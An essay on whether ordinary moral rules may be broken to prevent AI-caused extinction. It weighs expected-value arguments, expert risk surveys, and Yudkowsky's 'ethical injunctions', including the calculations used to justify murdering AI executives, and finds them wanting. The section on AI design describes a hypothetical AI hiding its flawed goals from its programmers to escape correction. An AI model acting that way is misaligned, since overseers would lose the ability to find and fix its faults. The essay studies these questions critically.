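# May Ordinary Moral Rules Be Broken to Prevent an AI Catastrophe?

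## Why does the prospect of extinction put moral rules in question?

Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it may kill every human being, perhaps within a decade. Their belief makes an old problem in moral philosophy practical. Would it still be wrong to kill, steal, cheat or lie if doing so made human extinction less likely?

Ordinary moral rules are the widely shared prohibitions on killing, violence, theft, fraud, lying and promise-breaking. To cross a line is to break one of these rules knowingly for the sake of a larger good, which in the AI case is survival. People who assert existential stakes claim that human extinction, or an equally permanent loss, depends on what somebody does. For example, a campaigner might say that everyone will die if an AI law is voted down.

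Moral philosophers disagree about why moral rules bind us. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Suppose a man owes a rich acquaintance £100, and a charity could do far more good with the money. A consequentialist in his position would give the money to the charity if that had better results overall, even after counting the acquaintance's anger and the damage to his own credit. A deontologist would repay the loan because he promised to.

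Most people judge actions both by moral rules and by their consequences. They seldom notice a conflict, since breaking a rule rarely does much good in daily life. But extinction would kill eight billion people, and almost anything one person could do to another seems minor by comparison.

### The argument for crossing a line

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Human extinction is the worst outcome, or close to it. It kills everyone alive and prevents everyone who would have lived later.
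2. The loss is so large that even a small cut in its probability is worth more than the harm done by any ordinary wrong.
3. This particular act breaks an ordinary moral rule, but it would make such a cut, and no innocent act would do as well.
4. When the stakes are this high, the balance of good over harm settles what a person may do.

It follows that the act is permissible, and perhaps obligatory.

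The claim about small cuts in risk relies on expected value, which multiplies the size of a result by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of rescuing fifty people counts as five expected lives. About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives (8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If the act is a murder, it takes one life. A murder that lowered the risk by only one in 8 billion would still break even, saving one expected life for the one it took. These figures leave out future people.

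The best-known figures for future people come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, which gives room for at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of normal length. He concludes that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The one-in-a-million cut above is a hundred times bigger than his, so on the same assumptions it is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now living.

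He treats this as the cautious estimate, since it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both included, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives. Even if that bound has only a 1% chance of being correct, Bostrom calculates, a cut of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs in fact multiply out to a larger number than the one he prints.)

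How much of this survives if one doubts that merely possible people count? Bostrom took up the question a decade earlier. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tells utilitarians, the consequentialists who want the greatest total well-being, that their whole duty comes down to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" But he also considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction takes something like 40 years from each living person. That is a huge disaster, but he places it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so that preventing it would be a very important aim without dominating every other. (He adds that the stakes become astronomical again if some people now alive might live long enough to share in a future among the stars.)

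Some critics also dispute the larger figures on their own terms. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts on how such estimates become inflated, begins with Bostrom's calculation. One problem is that the figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity getting through the present danger and then being fairly safe for a billion years. If every century instead carried a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this one would secure, on average, only about five centuries of human life, including this one. At 8 billion lives a century, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would then save about 40,000 lives in expectation, 250,000 times fewer than ten billion.

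This correction matters less than it seems to for the argument about breaking moral rules, however, because 40,000 and 8,000 are both still far more than one. Someone who wants to resist the conclusion can't rely only on a smaller estimate of the future's size.

A better objection is to the last premise, which people who make the argument can easily leave unstated. Large numbers show that preventing extinction would be very good, but not that one may kill to prevent it, and the philosophers who produced the numbers mostly say so. Bostrom proposes "maxipok", the rule that people should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but he calls it a rule of thumb, "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are clearly other moral ends. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future are the most important factor in what we ought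 to do. But according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, their reasoning applies only to actions that "do not violate any serious moral constraints".

Justifying the violation of a moral rule requires a stronger premise, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle: when enough value is at stake, moral constraints tend to become insignificant by comparison, and one ought simply to do whatever is best. In *Staking our future*, he argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting it. Consequentialists already accept the principle because they think one ought always to do whatever is best. Anyone else needs a reason to accept it, and the size of Bostrom's numbers is not by itself a reason.

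### Who believes that AI could end humanity?

Prominent AI experts share this belief. In 2023, experts signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, people inside the leading companies were speaking more bluntly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to keep AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that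 the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ* on its survey method (2025). It ran the latest round in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. In that round, 1,489 researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

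There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached for the latest round responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so the 10% median is not an estimate for extinction alone. The answers also varied widely, with a quarter of respondents saying 1% or less and another quarter saying 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that "the field can't agree on anything".

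Some experts reject the belief outright. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards fears of an unstoppable AI takeover as overblown and worries more about centralised control of the technology, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.9%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can test the prediction. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts one common extinction scenario, a machine-designed plague. He told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) that such a plague would more likely fail than work, because so many steps have to go right in order. In a poll of 50 Nordic experts, three mathematicians put the risk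 at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a further group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* (2026) from the Swedish news service Omni.

### An estimate, not a fact

In a thought experiment, a philosopher can stipulate that a bomb will go off unless someone tortures a prisoner. In reality, someone who breaks a moral rule to prevent AI from causing extinction is relying on a claim with several parts, each of which may be false.

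The overall probability of extinction attracts most of the argument, but it probably matters least to the calculation. LeCun's figure of 0.01% is still a hundred times larger than a reduction of one in a million, so even a near-total sceptic could, on paper, arrive at the figure of 8,000 expected lives saved. The result depends on how much the act would change the probability, which the survey questions above don't measure. A researcher may have good reasons for saying 10% and still have no idea whether sabotaging a particular laboratory would raise that figure, lower it or leave it unchanged.

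The direction of the effect is as uncertain as its size. A saboteur might think there is a 51% chance that the plan lowers the risk by one in a million, and a 49% chance that a public backlash raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit then falls from 8,000 lives to 160. If two percentage points move from the first possibility to the second, the expected result is a loss of 160 lives, on top of any harm the sabotage does directly. The case for sabotage therefore depends on a political judgement that no one could make to within two percentage points.

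Bostrom also warns against complacency about very small estimated risks, because the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much greater than the estimated risk. The same reasoning applies at least as well to very small estimated benefits. If someone calculates that a murder would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far greater than one in a million.

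A person can therefore fully believe that AI threatens extinction and still reject the conclusion that moral rules may be broken to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear of extinction from AI, is an example. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but that unlawful violence would do nothing to stop it because other researchers and companies would carry on. He disputes what violence would achieve without lowering his estimate of the danger.

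### The acts in dispute and the main answers

The gravest act the argument might permit is killing a researcher or an executive, and someone may already have tried it. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* (Duffy, 2026) describes a criminal complaint against the man accused of the April 2026 attack on the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the complaint, the man carried a document about killing Altman. The argument might also permit sabotaging a data centre, which might injure nobody, or defrauding customers to pay for safety research. In lesser cases, an advocate exaggerates the evidence, an employee breaks a promise of confidentiality, or a protester openly blocks a company's entrance and waits for the police.

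There is no reason to expect one answer for all of these acts. A killing can't be undone, whereas a liar can sometimes correct a lie. The protester acts openly and lets the public judge, while fraud depends on concealment. The expected-value argument is also strongest for the milder acts, because the smaller the wrong, the smaller the benefit needed to outweigh it. Someone who would never consider murder may find it easy to distort the truth slightly before a committee.

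Philosophers and activists have given four main answers to the general question of whether moral rules may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. Absolutists say never, because some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. A second group says never in practice. They accept that breaking a rule could be right in some imaginable case, but think that people who believe they have found one are so often mistaken, or do so much damage to trust by acting on it, that they should treat the rule as having no exceptions. Threshold deontologists would break a rule only when the harm of obeying it passes some very high level; *In defense of stakes sensitivity* notes that moderate deontologists let even the most serious constraints give way. Straightforward consequentialists would break a rule whenever they expect better results overall, after counting the backlash, the lost trust and the chance of error.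 A consequentialist who counts these honestly may refuse every act on the list, while a threshold deontologist who is certain that the world will end next year may accept some of them.

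## What is an ethical injunction?

The best-known argument for never breaking moral rules in practice uses Yudkowsky's idea of an ethical injunction, a rule against an act that holds even when a person concludes that the act is right. Anyone who knew that the act was right would have no reason to refuse, but a person deciding what to do has only their own conclusion that it is right, and Yudkowsky thinks that for some acts this conclusion is usually wrong.

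### An AI that switches itself off

The idea of an ethical injunction began in AI design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to build an AI that would stay benevolent even after it became far more intelligent than its makers, and proposed giving it some standing policies, called injunctions. An agent adopts an injunction once and then applies it without reconsidering each case. Leaving early for the airport is a human example. The policy looks like a mistake on most trips because the traveller wastes half an hour, but missing a flight is much worse than waiting.

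Yudkowsky thinks a good enough reasoner could work out the right margin before each trip. Humans do it badly because they make the estimate while tempted to spend five more minutes on email, and the temptation affects the estimate. A dieter who eats a 50-calorie cookie "just once" has a similar problem, since the same excuse will be available for the next hundred cookies. People do better in such cases if they decide beforehand and don't reconsider.

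An ethical injunction, as Yudkowsky defines it, has "no preconditions for violation", because someone who breaks it is more likely to be wrong than right to do so. His main example for an AI is that it should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. They find and correct faults by watching the system, so concealment would prevent repairs. He argues that if a young AI expects its programmers to panic and rewrite it when they see what it is thinking, they are probably right to panic.

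Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose that 10,000 of a million young AIs have faulty goals, and that all 10,000 decide to deceive their programmers. Suppose that 99 of the 990,000 sound AIs also decide to deceive, and are right to, because a programmer is about to make a terrible mistake. An AI that finds itself deciding to deceive then has about a 1% chance of being right. Checking its reasons can't improve those odds much because, as Yudkowsky points out, the justification might look the same to the AI in both cases. He also thinks that mistaken concealment would do far more harm than justified concealment would do good, so the rule could make sense even if the odds were much better than 1%.

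Yudkowsky returned to the example in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*. He imagines an AI that can rewrite its own code and whose goals are unfinished. An error makes it want a universe filled with tiny smiley faces. It realises that its programmers would correct this if they knew, so it has a motive to hide the change. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes a rule that the AI carry out a controlled shutdown if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is the right thing to do.

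The shutdown has to be automatic. While the AI's goals are still sound, it can predict that a later version of itself that wants to deceive the programmers has probably malfunctioned. It can also predict that this later version, given a chance to reconsider, would compare a universe with smiley faces to one without them and decide not to shut down. A last-minute check would therefore rely on the same faulty goals that made the shutdown necessary. Yudkowsky had made this point about safeguards in general in 2001. He argued that a safeguard is worth much less if it blocks only the deceptions that the future AI considers unjustified, since the worry is that the future AI will be wrong about which ones are justified.

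He acknowledged that such a rule has limits, because an AI that has gone badly wrong probably won't care about its injunctions, and one that still cares enough to obey them may hardly need them. He thought the main benefit came earlier, when a sound AI could help its programmers prepare for its possible failure. For example, it could write a readable record of its thoughts to storage that it couldn't alter, so that any intention to deceive would be recorded before the deception began. He admitted in 2008 that he hadn't worked out the mathematics of how a self-modifying AI would preserve the shutdown rule through its revisions.

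It is also hard to say when the rule against concealment should end. Yudkowsky could imagine cases in which a vastly superhuman AI ought to hide things from him, so the rule shouldn't last forever. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably malfunctioned, much like a person who thinks, "I'm far too altruistic to need to worry about being corrupted by power." In 2001 he tentatively suggested that an AI could safely be exempt once its intelligence was superhuman, with a margin for error, because an AI whose goals were still sound would have no urge to overrate itself. He had no similar exemption for humans, because they do have that urge.

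Anthropic uses a similar structure in Claude's constitution, which it published in 2026 to describe how it wants its AI model to behave. The constitution includes a few hard constraints that Anthropic intends Claude to keep even when it meets a persuasive argument for breaking them. Claude can satisfy these constraints by refusing, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's example has to shut down, because its decision to deceive is itself evidence of a fault.

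### From machines to people

Yudkowsky says he introduced the AI mainly to make the human case clearer. His first injunction for humans is that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake.

The essay is part of a series he posted over eight days in October 2008. The series is now on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *Why Does Power Corrupt?* gives an evolutionary explanation of why people abuse power once they have it. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* uses that explanation to argue for rules against murdering people or seizing power, even for the common good. *Ethical Inhibitions* suggests that conscience evolved because people underestimate their chances of getting caught. *Prices or Bindings?* defends ethical commitments that hold even when the world is at stake,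 using the example of a priest who keeps a killer's confession secret. *Ethics Notes* answers readers' comments and explains that a finished AI should discard any injunction that assumes its programmers know better.

The odd wording, "even if it is the right thing to do", is deliberate. "Even if it *seems* right" would be more accurate, but Yudkowsky explains in *Ends Don't Justify Means* that people who want to seize power would reply that it doesn't just seem right, it is right. A mistaken conclusion feels the same as a correct one, so a rule limited to acts that seem right would never stop anyone who was sure of themselves.

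In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky gives two grounds for having such rules. One is that humans run on what he calls corrupted hardware, minds that evolved to mistake self-serving acts for altruistic ones. A revolutionary may sincerely believe that he is overthrowing a tyrant for the good of the people, and still end up with the tyrant's palace and privileges, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. (The next section examines the evidence for this claim.) If someone announces that it is time to rob a few banks for the greater good, Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that their mind has gone wrong than that the robbery is justified. He doesn't claim that such a robbery could never turn out well. But a good outcome wouldn't show that the decision was sensible, just as a lottery win doesn't show that buying the ticket was sensible, since nobody can know beforehand that their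 ticket will win.

The other ground is the black-swan bet, a choice that usually turns out well but sometimes fails disastrously for reasons outside the chooser's model. Such a bet could mislead even a perfectly unselfish person. Suppose that each lie a campaigner tells gains her one unit of support, but that one lie in twenty is exposed in some way she hasn't imagined and loses her a hundred units. On average, each lie loses her about four units. Yet there is a 60% chance that her first ten lies all succeed, in which case she would conclude from experience that she should carry on.

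A rule that rests on black swans needs evidence from outside the chooser's own model, and Yudkowsky says history provides it for certain kinds of act. We can learn a good deal from history about political murder or fraud for a good cause, but less about acts with few precedents, such as sabotaging a data centre to delay a new AI model, where we have to judge which older cases are similar enough to count.

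### Lying to oneself and to the public

Yudkowsky is most confident about the injunction against self-deception. He thinks deceiving yourself is much riskier than lying to others, because a liar still knows the truth and can watch for trouble. People who have talked themselves into a false belief can't even estimate the harm it might do them. His example is someone who finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor. The belief may have given comfort for decades, but a single failure can be disastrous. He contrasts this with someone hiding Jews in the basement who practises believing that nobody is there before a Gestapo officer arrives, because that person is putting on an act and still knows the truth.

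He grants that many people have been better off with a false belief, but he doubts that anyone could have known this in advance and chosen the belief for that reason. Some of his supporting claims are less convincing. For example, he says that humanity's failure to freeze the dead for later revival outweighs all the happiness people ever got from believing in an afterlife. This will persuade only readers who already expect such revival to work.

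Self-deception is particularly dangerous for someone considering breaking a moral rule to prevent extinction. Suppose an activist finds it motivating to believe that disaster is certain, and gradually stops noticing evidence against it. When she later decides what she may do to prevent the disaster, she bases her calculation on a belief she adopted because it motivated her.

The essay also discusses an early version of the proposal to lie for the cause. People had told Yudkowsky to lie about the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world, because this would win him more supporters. He replied that they had no idea of the risks. Besides corrupted hardware and black-swan bets, he mentions that a liar must protect the lie from every truth that might expose it, and from the methods people use to find the truth. For example, a campaigner who invents an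 accident at an AI laboratory must also explain why no employee remembers it, and then why nobody should trust the journalist who checked.

Yudkowsky also noticed that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always argue for looser rules. He found this suspicious because the modern world is more complicated than the one in which the old rules arose, and one would expect some of them to need tightening. He says he had to make his own ethics much stricter than what his parents taught him. Checking whether people argue only for looser rules is a reasonable test for bias, since honest mistakes about ethics ought to go in both directions. But his evidence is only his impression of the people who argued with him, and someone who had privately decided to be more scrupulous would have had less reason to argue.

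### Why not allow for the risks and then decide?

Yudkowsky raises the obvious objection himself. If people know about corrupted hardware and black swans, they can include both in the calculation. A would-be bank robber could reduce the expected benefit to allow for his own bias, reduce it again for disasters he hasn't foreseen, and rob the bank if the result is still positive.

His main reply uses the example of an AI that has just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips. He would want it to shut down, not consider all the warnings it had received and then judge whether they applied. "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" he asks. The bias that inflated the robber's first estimate can also make his correction too small.

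Existential stakes make this problem much worse. On the figures in the previous section, a murder that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives. Suppose the murderer decides that he is probably fooling himself and discounts the benefit by 99%. The murder still saves 80 expected lives and takes one. To reverse the result, he would have to discount the benefit by nearly 99.99%, and nobody knows their own bias that precisely. A person who recalculates will therefore nearly always conclude that the murder is permissible, whether or not the original estimate was any good. But if the estimate is correct, obeying the injunction loses thousands of expected lives, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on such estimates being wrong far more often than they are right.

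He also says that his ethical inhibitions had protected him from deep mistakes that he had no idea he was making. But he doesn't think that inherited rules are always wiser than the person who follows them. He considers "Am I still dumber than my ethics?" a fair question whose answer isn't automatically yes. He does rule out waiting until one is really tempted and then trying to answer it for that occasion. As in the airport example, the policy should be revised before the pressure starts.

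It is harder to say which rules deserve this protection. A sect could teach its members never to question their leader, on the ground that anyone who doubts him is far more likely to be wrong than right. Yudkowsky's argument has the same form, so protecting a rule this way requires evidence that people who doubt it are usually wrong, and the sect's leader is the least suitable person to supply that evidence.

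### Consequentialism for unreliable minds

Yudkowsky is a consequentialist, not a deontologist, even though injunctions forbid acts that seem to have the best results. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he says that he tries to follow the prohibitions that let people live in peace with one another. He thinks people should follow them because of what happens when they don't, not because the prohibitions are right in themselves. He calls this view "reflective consequentialism", meaning that consequentialists should also consider the consequences of reasoning in a certain way with the brains they have.

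Yudkowsky tests it on a standard thought experiment, in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one innocent person in front of it. He first answers that no human could be as certain of the facts as the story requires, but then calls this answer a dodge, because he thinks we do face such choices in reality. Every legal system, for instance, in effect accepts that jailing the guilty means jailing some innocent people too. He wouldn't push anyone himself, but if a well-designed AI with no tendency to be corrupted by power judged that it should sacrifice one person to save five, he wouldn't treat that as a sign of malfunction.

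He also describes hypothetical creatures that would need the opposite rule. They evolved to overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves, and might refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Their rule would be that the ends do *not* prohibit the means, so that they would sometimes help themselves even when it seemed wrong. On this view, a moral rule corrects for a bias in judgment, and the right rule depends on the direction of the bias.

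Yudkowsky is also unsure how far the rules extend. Near the end of *Ethical Injunctions*, he writes that he doesn't know whether he can endorse absolute injunctions that "bind over all possible epistemic states of a human brain". There might be some combination of evidence and circumstances in which a person should break the rule. In the same essay, he declines to condemn the wartime saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* with civilians on board. Readers who treat him as an absolutist overlook these passages, although *Prices or Bindings?*, which he posted the next day, sounds much closer to absolutism.

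The reservation leaves a serious gap because Yudkowsky gives no test for recognising an exceptional case, and someone who believes that AI is about to kill everyone may well think this is one. He says only that he was "completely unimpressed" by people who eagerly told him that some unethical act was rational because of its benefits. That is a reason to distrust those people, but it doesn't tell a careful and reluctant person what to do.

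### Four reasons not to rob a bank

Ethical injunctions are easier to understand when compared with other kinds of rule. Suppose someone could rob a bank and give the money to a charity that would save many lives.

Someone considering robbing a bank to fund a charity might refuse because of a rule of thumb that robberies usually do more harm than good. In that case, she should change her mind if she has good evidence that this robbery is an exception, for example because the vault is unguarded, the money is insured and the charity is excellent. Under an ethical injunction, she should still refuse even if she believes she has found an exception, because people who rob banks for charity would believe the same thing.

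With a deontological prohibition, she refuses because robbery wrongs the people whose money it is, which would be just as true if she never made mistakes. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, a later post on Less Wrong, distinguishes deontology from consequentialism by when their reasons occur. Deontological reasons lie in the past, like a promise, and consequentialist ones lie in the future. The reasons behind an injunction lie in the future, since they concern the damage that people do when they trust this sort of reasoning. So if she could judge robberies reliably, she might no longer need the injunction, but a deontologist would still object to the robbery.

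She might also refuse simply because robbery is illegal. A legislature makes that rule and can change it, and the bank's customers can rely on it without knowing anything about her character. If she breaks it, a judge decides whether she had an excuse. An ethical injunction can cover acts that no law forbids, such as deceiving oneself, but the only person who enforces it is the one who wants to break it.

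The comparison with the AI is weakest here, because programmers might be able to build a machine that shuts down automatically, whereas a person who has resolved never to rob a bank is still able to rob one. She has to rely on the strength of her own commitment. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that people keep unconditional commitments better than conditional ones, and that merely imagining the circumstances in which one would give up a commitment removes at least half of its psychological strength. He cited no experiment for that figure. But if he is roughly right, someone who suspects that a rule has exceptions still has a practical reason to treat it as having none.

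## Should you trust your own conclusion that a rule must be broken?

It makes sense to keep a rule against one's own later judgement only if that judgement is usually wrong. Yudkowsky argues that it usually is, because people are biased in favour of breaking rules when they stand to gain, and breaking a serious moral rule is rarely the best thing to do. On his account, most people who conclude that they must cross a line are mistaken, and the total harm they do outweighs the good done by the few who are right. People also can't tell which group they are in by thinking it over again. If these claims are true, a group of people who never cross a line will do better than a group who cross whenever it seems right.

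In a 2008 comment on *Ethical Injunctions*, the philosopher Toby Ord said he thought the phrase "even if it's the right thing to do" was confused. He suggested replacing it with a rule never to do X, even if you are exceedingly confident that it is right, and he expected this to be true for some acts. On his version, the question is which acts people misjudge so often that even great confidence is poor evidence of being right.

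### A rare need and a common mistake

Imagine 100,000 people who reason well and are each wondering whether to break a serious moral rule to prevent a disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking the rule is truly necessary in 1 case in 1,000, or for 100 of these people, and that 90 of them realise it. Only 5% of the other 99,900 wrongly reach the same conclusion, but that is 4,995 people. Of the 5,085 people convinced that they must break the rule, only 90, or about 1.8%, are right.

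Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

These people judge about 95% of cases correctly, but most of those who conclude that they must break a rule are still wrong because real need is so rare. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or foolish. A self-serving bias raises the 5% error rate, so an even larger share of them are wrong.

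The result depends heavily on how often crossing the line is really necessary. If it were necessary in 1 case in 10, two-thirds of the people convinced that they had to do it would be right. The figure of 1 in 1,000 measures how often an act of this kind is necessary and would work. It doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't conclude from that alone that the figure is far too low. Yudkowsky complains that the people who come to him with plans to do something unethical don't "look twice and then a third time for alternatives" before deciding that they have none.

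We have no reliable historical figure either. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky mentions "historical statistics" that seem to justify the old prohibitions, but gives none. Even single cases are hard to classify. When Norwegian saboteurs boarded the ferry *Hydro* to destroy a shipment of heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, a watchman found them but let them stay because their leader, Knut Haukelid, said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky, who recounts this in *Ethical Injunctions*, thinks that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. If so, the sinking may have been unnecessary, even though it is one of the best examples of killing innocent people to prevent a catastrophe.

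### When a mistake can also bring on the catastrophe

A 1.8% chance of being right won't deter someone who is weighing enormous stakes. On the figures used earlier, a murder that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives. A murder with only a 1.8% chance of doing this, and no benefit otherwise, still saves about 142 expected lives and takes one. Counting future generations makes the murder look even more worthwhile.

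This calculation assumes that a mistaken murder harms only its victim. But the murder might also make extinction more likely, for example by discrediting everyone who warns about AI or by leading companies to work in greater secrecy. Suppose breaking the rule reduces the risk of extinction by *g* if justified and increases it by *h* if mistaken, the chance of being right is *p*, and *V* lives are at stake. The expected gain is then *p* × *g* × *V*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *h* × *V*. *V* cancels, so the gain is larger only if *g* ÷ *h* is more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, which is about 55 here.

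Suppose that a justified murder reduces the risk by one in a million and a mistaken one increases it by the same amount. With 8 billion lives at stake, the murder saves about 142 lives in expectation and loses about 7,858. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, both numbers are 1.25 million times larger, so the size of the future can't help to justify the murder. For the murder to be worthwhile, a justified one would have to reduce the risk more than 55 times as much as a mistaken one increases it.

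The weak point is the assumption that every mistaken crossing backfires. Suppose that only some do, each raising the risk by as much as a justified crossing lowers it, and that the rest don't affect it. If one mistaken crossing in ten backfires, the expected loss is still more than five times the gain. If only one in a hundred does, the gain is nearly twice the loss. The two are equal when about one in 55 backfires. It would be rash to assume a lower rate for a public killing. The rate might be lower for a small lie that nobody discovers, but the liar is the one predicting that nobody will discover it.

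### How self-serving is moral reasoning?

Experiments show that people's sense of fairness shifts towards their own interests, though they can't measure how often people convince themselves that murder or sabotage is right. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One student played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. They guessed what the judge had awarded, then tried to agree on a settlement. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants. When students learned their roles only after reading the papers, the gap shrank by more than half, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. The students were probably sincere, because they earned a bonus for guessing accurately. They seem to have read the same evidence differently once they knew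 which side they were on.

People also avoid learning things that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable. In a typical experiment, participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and can click for free to find out which option leaves a stranger with much less. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% didn't look, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. Some of the 40% may not have bothered to click. An activist could make the same mistake without lying to himself, if he never asks the colleague who is most likely to say his plan will backfire.

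On the other hand, most people don't take every advantage they can get. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. Many of the participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. Nobody could catch an individual lying, yet on average people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

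The closest evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about power comes from Bendahan and colleagues' *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). In a study of 478 people, leaders decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or with more options for dividing the money, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. In a second study, of 240 people, more honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

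Some well-known results in this field are unreliable. A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top. A leading journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of the experiments. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) found that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in 19 laboratories with 4,674 people and found no such effect. This matters for injunctions because it suggests that merely remembering a moral rule doesn't do much to restrain people.

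The evidence supports part of what Yudkowsky says, that people can sincerely mistake their interests for fairness and that power makes selfish behaviour more common. It doesn't show that this tendency evolved because ancestors who seized power in good faith had more children. Readers objected to this evolutionary claim in 2008, and one commenter on *Ethical Injunctions* asked for solid data on how strong the effects were. A simpler explanation may be that power turns ordinary habits into abuses, without any special adaptation. For example, doing favours for friends is kind in a builder but corrupt in a politician. Yudkowsky needs the evolutionary story mainly for his claim that a well-designed AI wouldn't share the fault. The mistakes justify distrust in humans because they are common, whatever caused them.

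The experiments also involve small sums and participants who gain personally, so they provide little evidence about someone who would risk life in prison to sabotage a laboratory.

### Correcting for one's own bias

The 1.8% calculation might seem to refute Yudkowsky by showing that an injunction is unnecessary. It accounts for error and then weighs the consequences, as his critics recommend, and with those figures it gives the cautious answer.

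The person who wants to act chooses the figures, so he can allow for his own bias and still get the answer he wants. Suppose he thinks that breaking the rule is necessary in 1 case in 100, since these are dangerous times, and that people as careful as he is reach that conclusion wrongly only 1% of the time. Neither figure looks absurd. Together they raise his chance of being right from 1.8% to 48%, and to justify acting, breaking the rule when he is right now has to do only slightly more good than breaking it by mistake does harm.

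A commenter on *Ethical Injunctions* made a similar argument from the outside view, which means judging a plan by the record of similar plans. Everyone who has carried out an evil scheme for the greater good had calculated that it was justified, he argued, so such a calculation lends a new scheme no credibility. He compared this with medical trials. Some critics object that trials withhold a promising treatment from some patients, and others that they inflict an unproven one. Both groups think they already know whether the treatment works, but a randomised trial lets doctors find out without relying on either group's judgement. A saboteur can't run a trial of his plan, but he could show his figures to someone who doesn't want them to support it.

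Yudkowsky overreaches when he says that a major sign of having understood the reasons for ethics is that you don't do the things that used to seem unethical. If someone studies his argument and still decides to break a moral rule, he can say they didn't understand it. That may often be true, but he could say it just as easily if his argument were wrong.

### Rules that protect leaders

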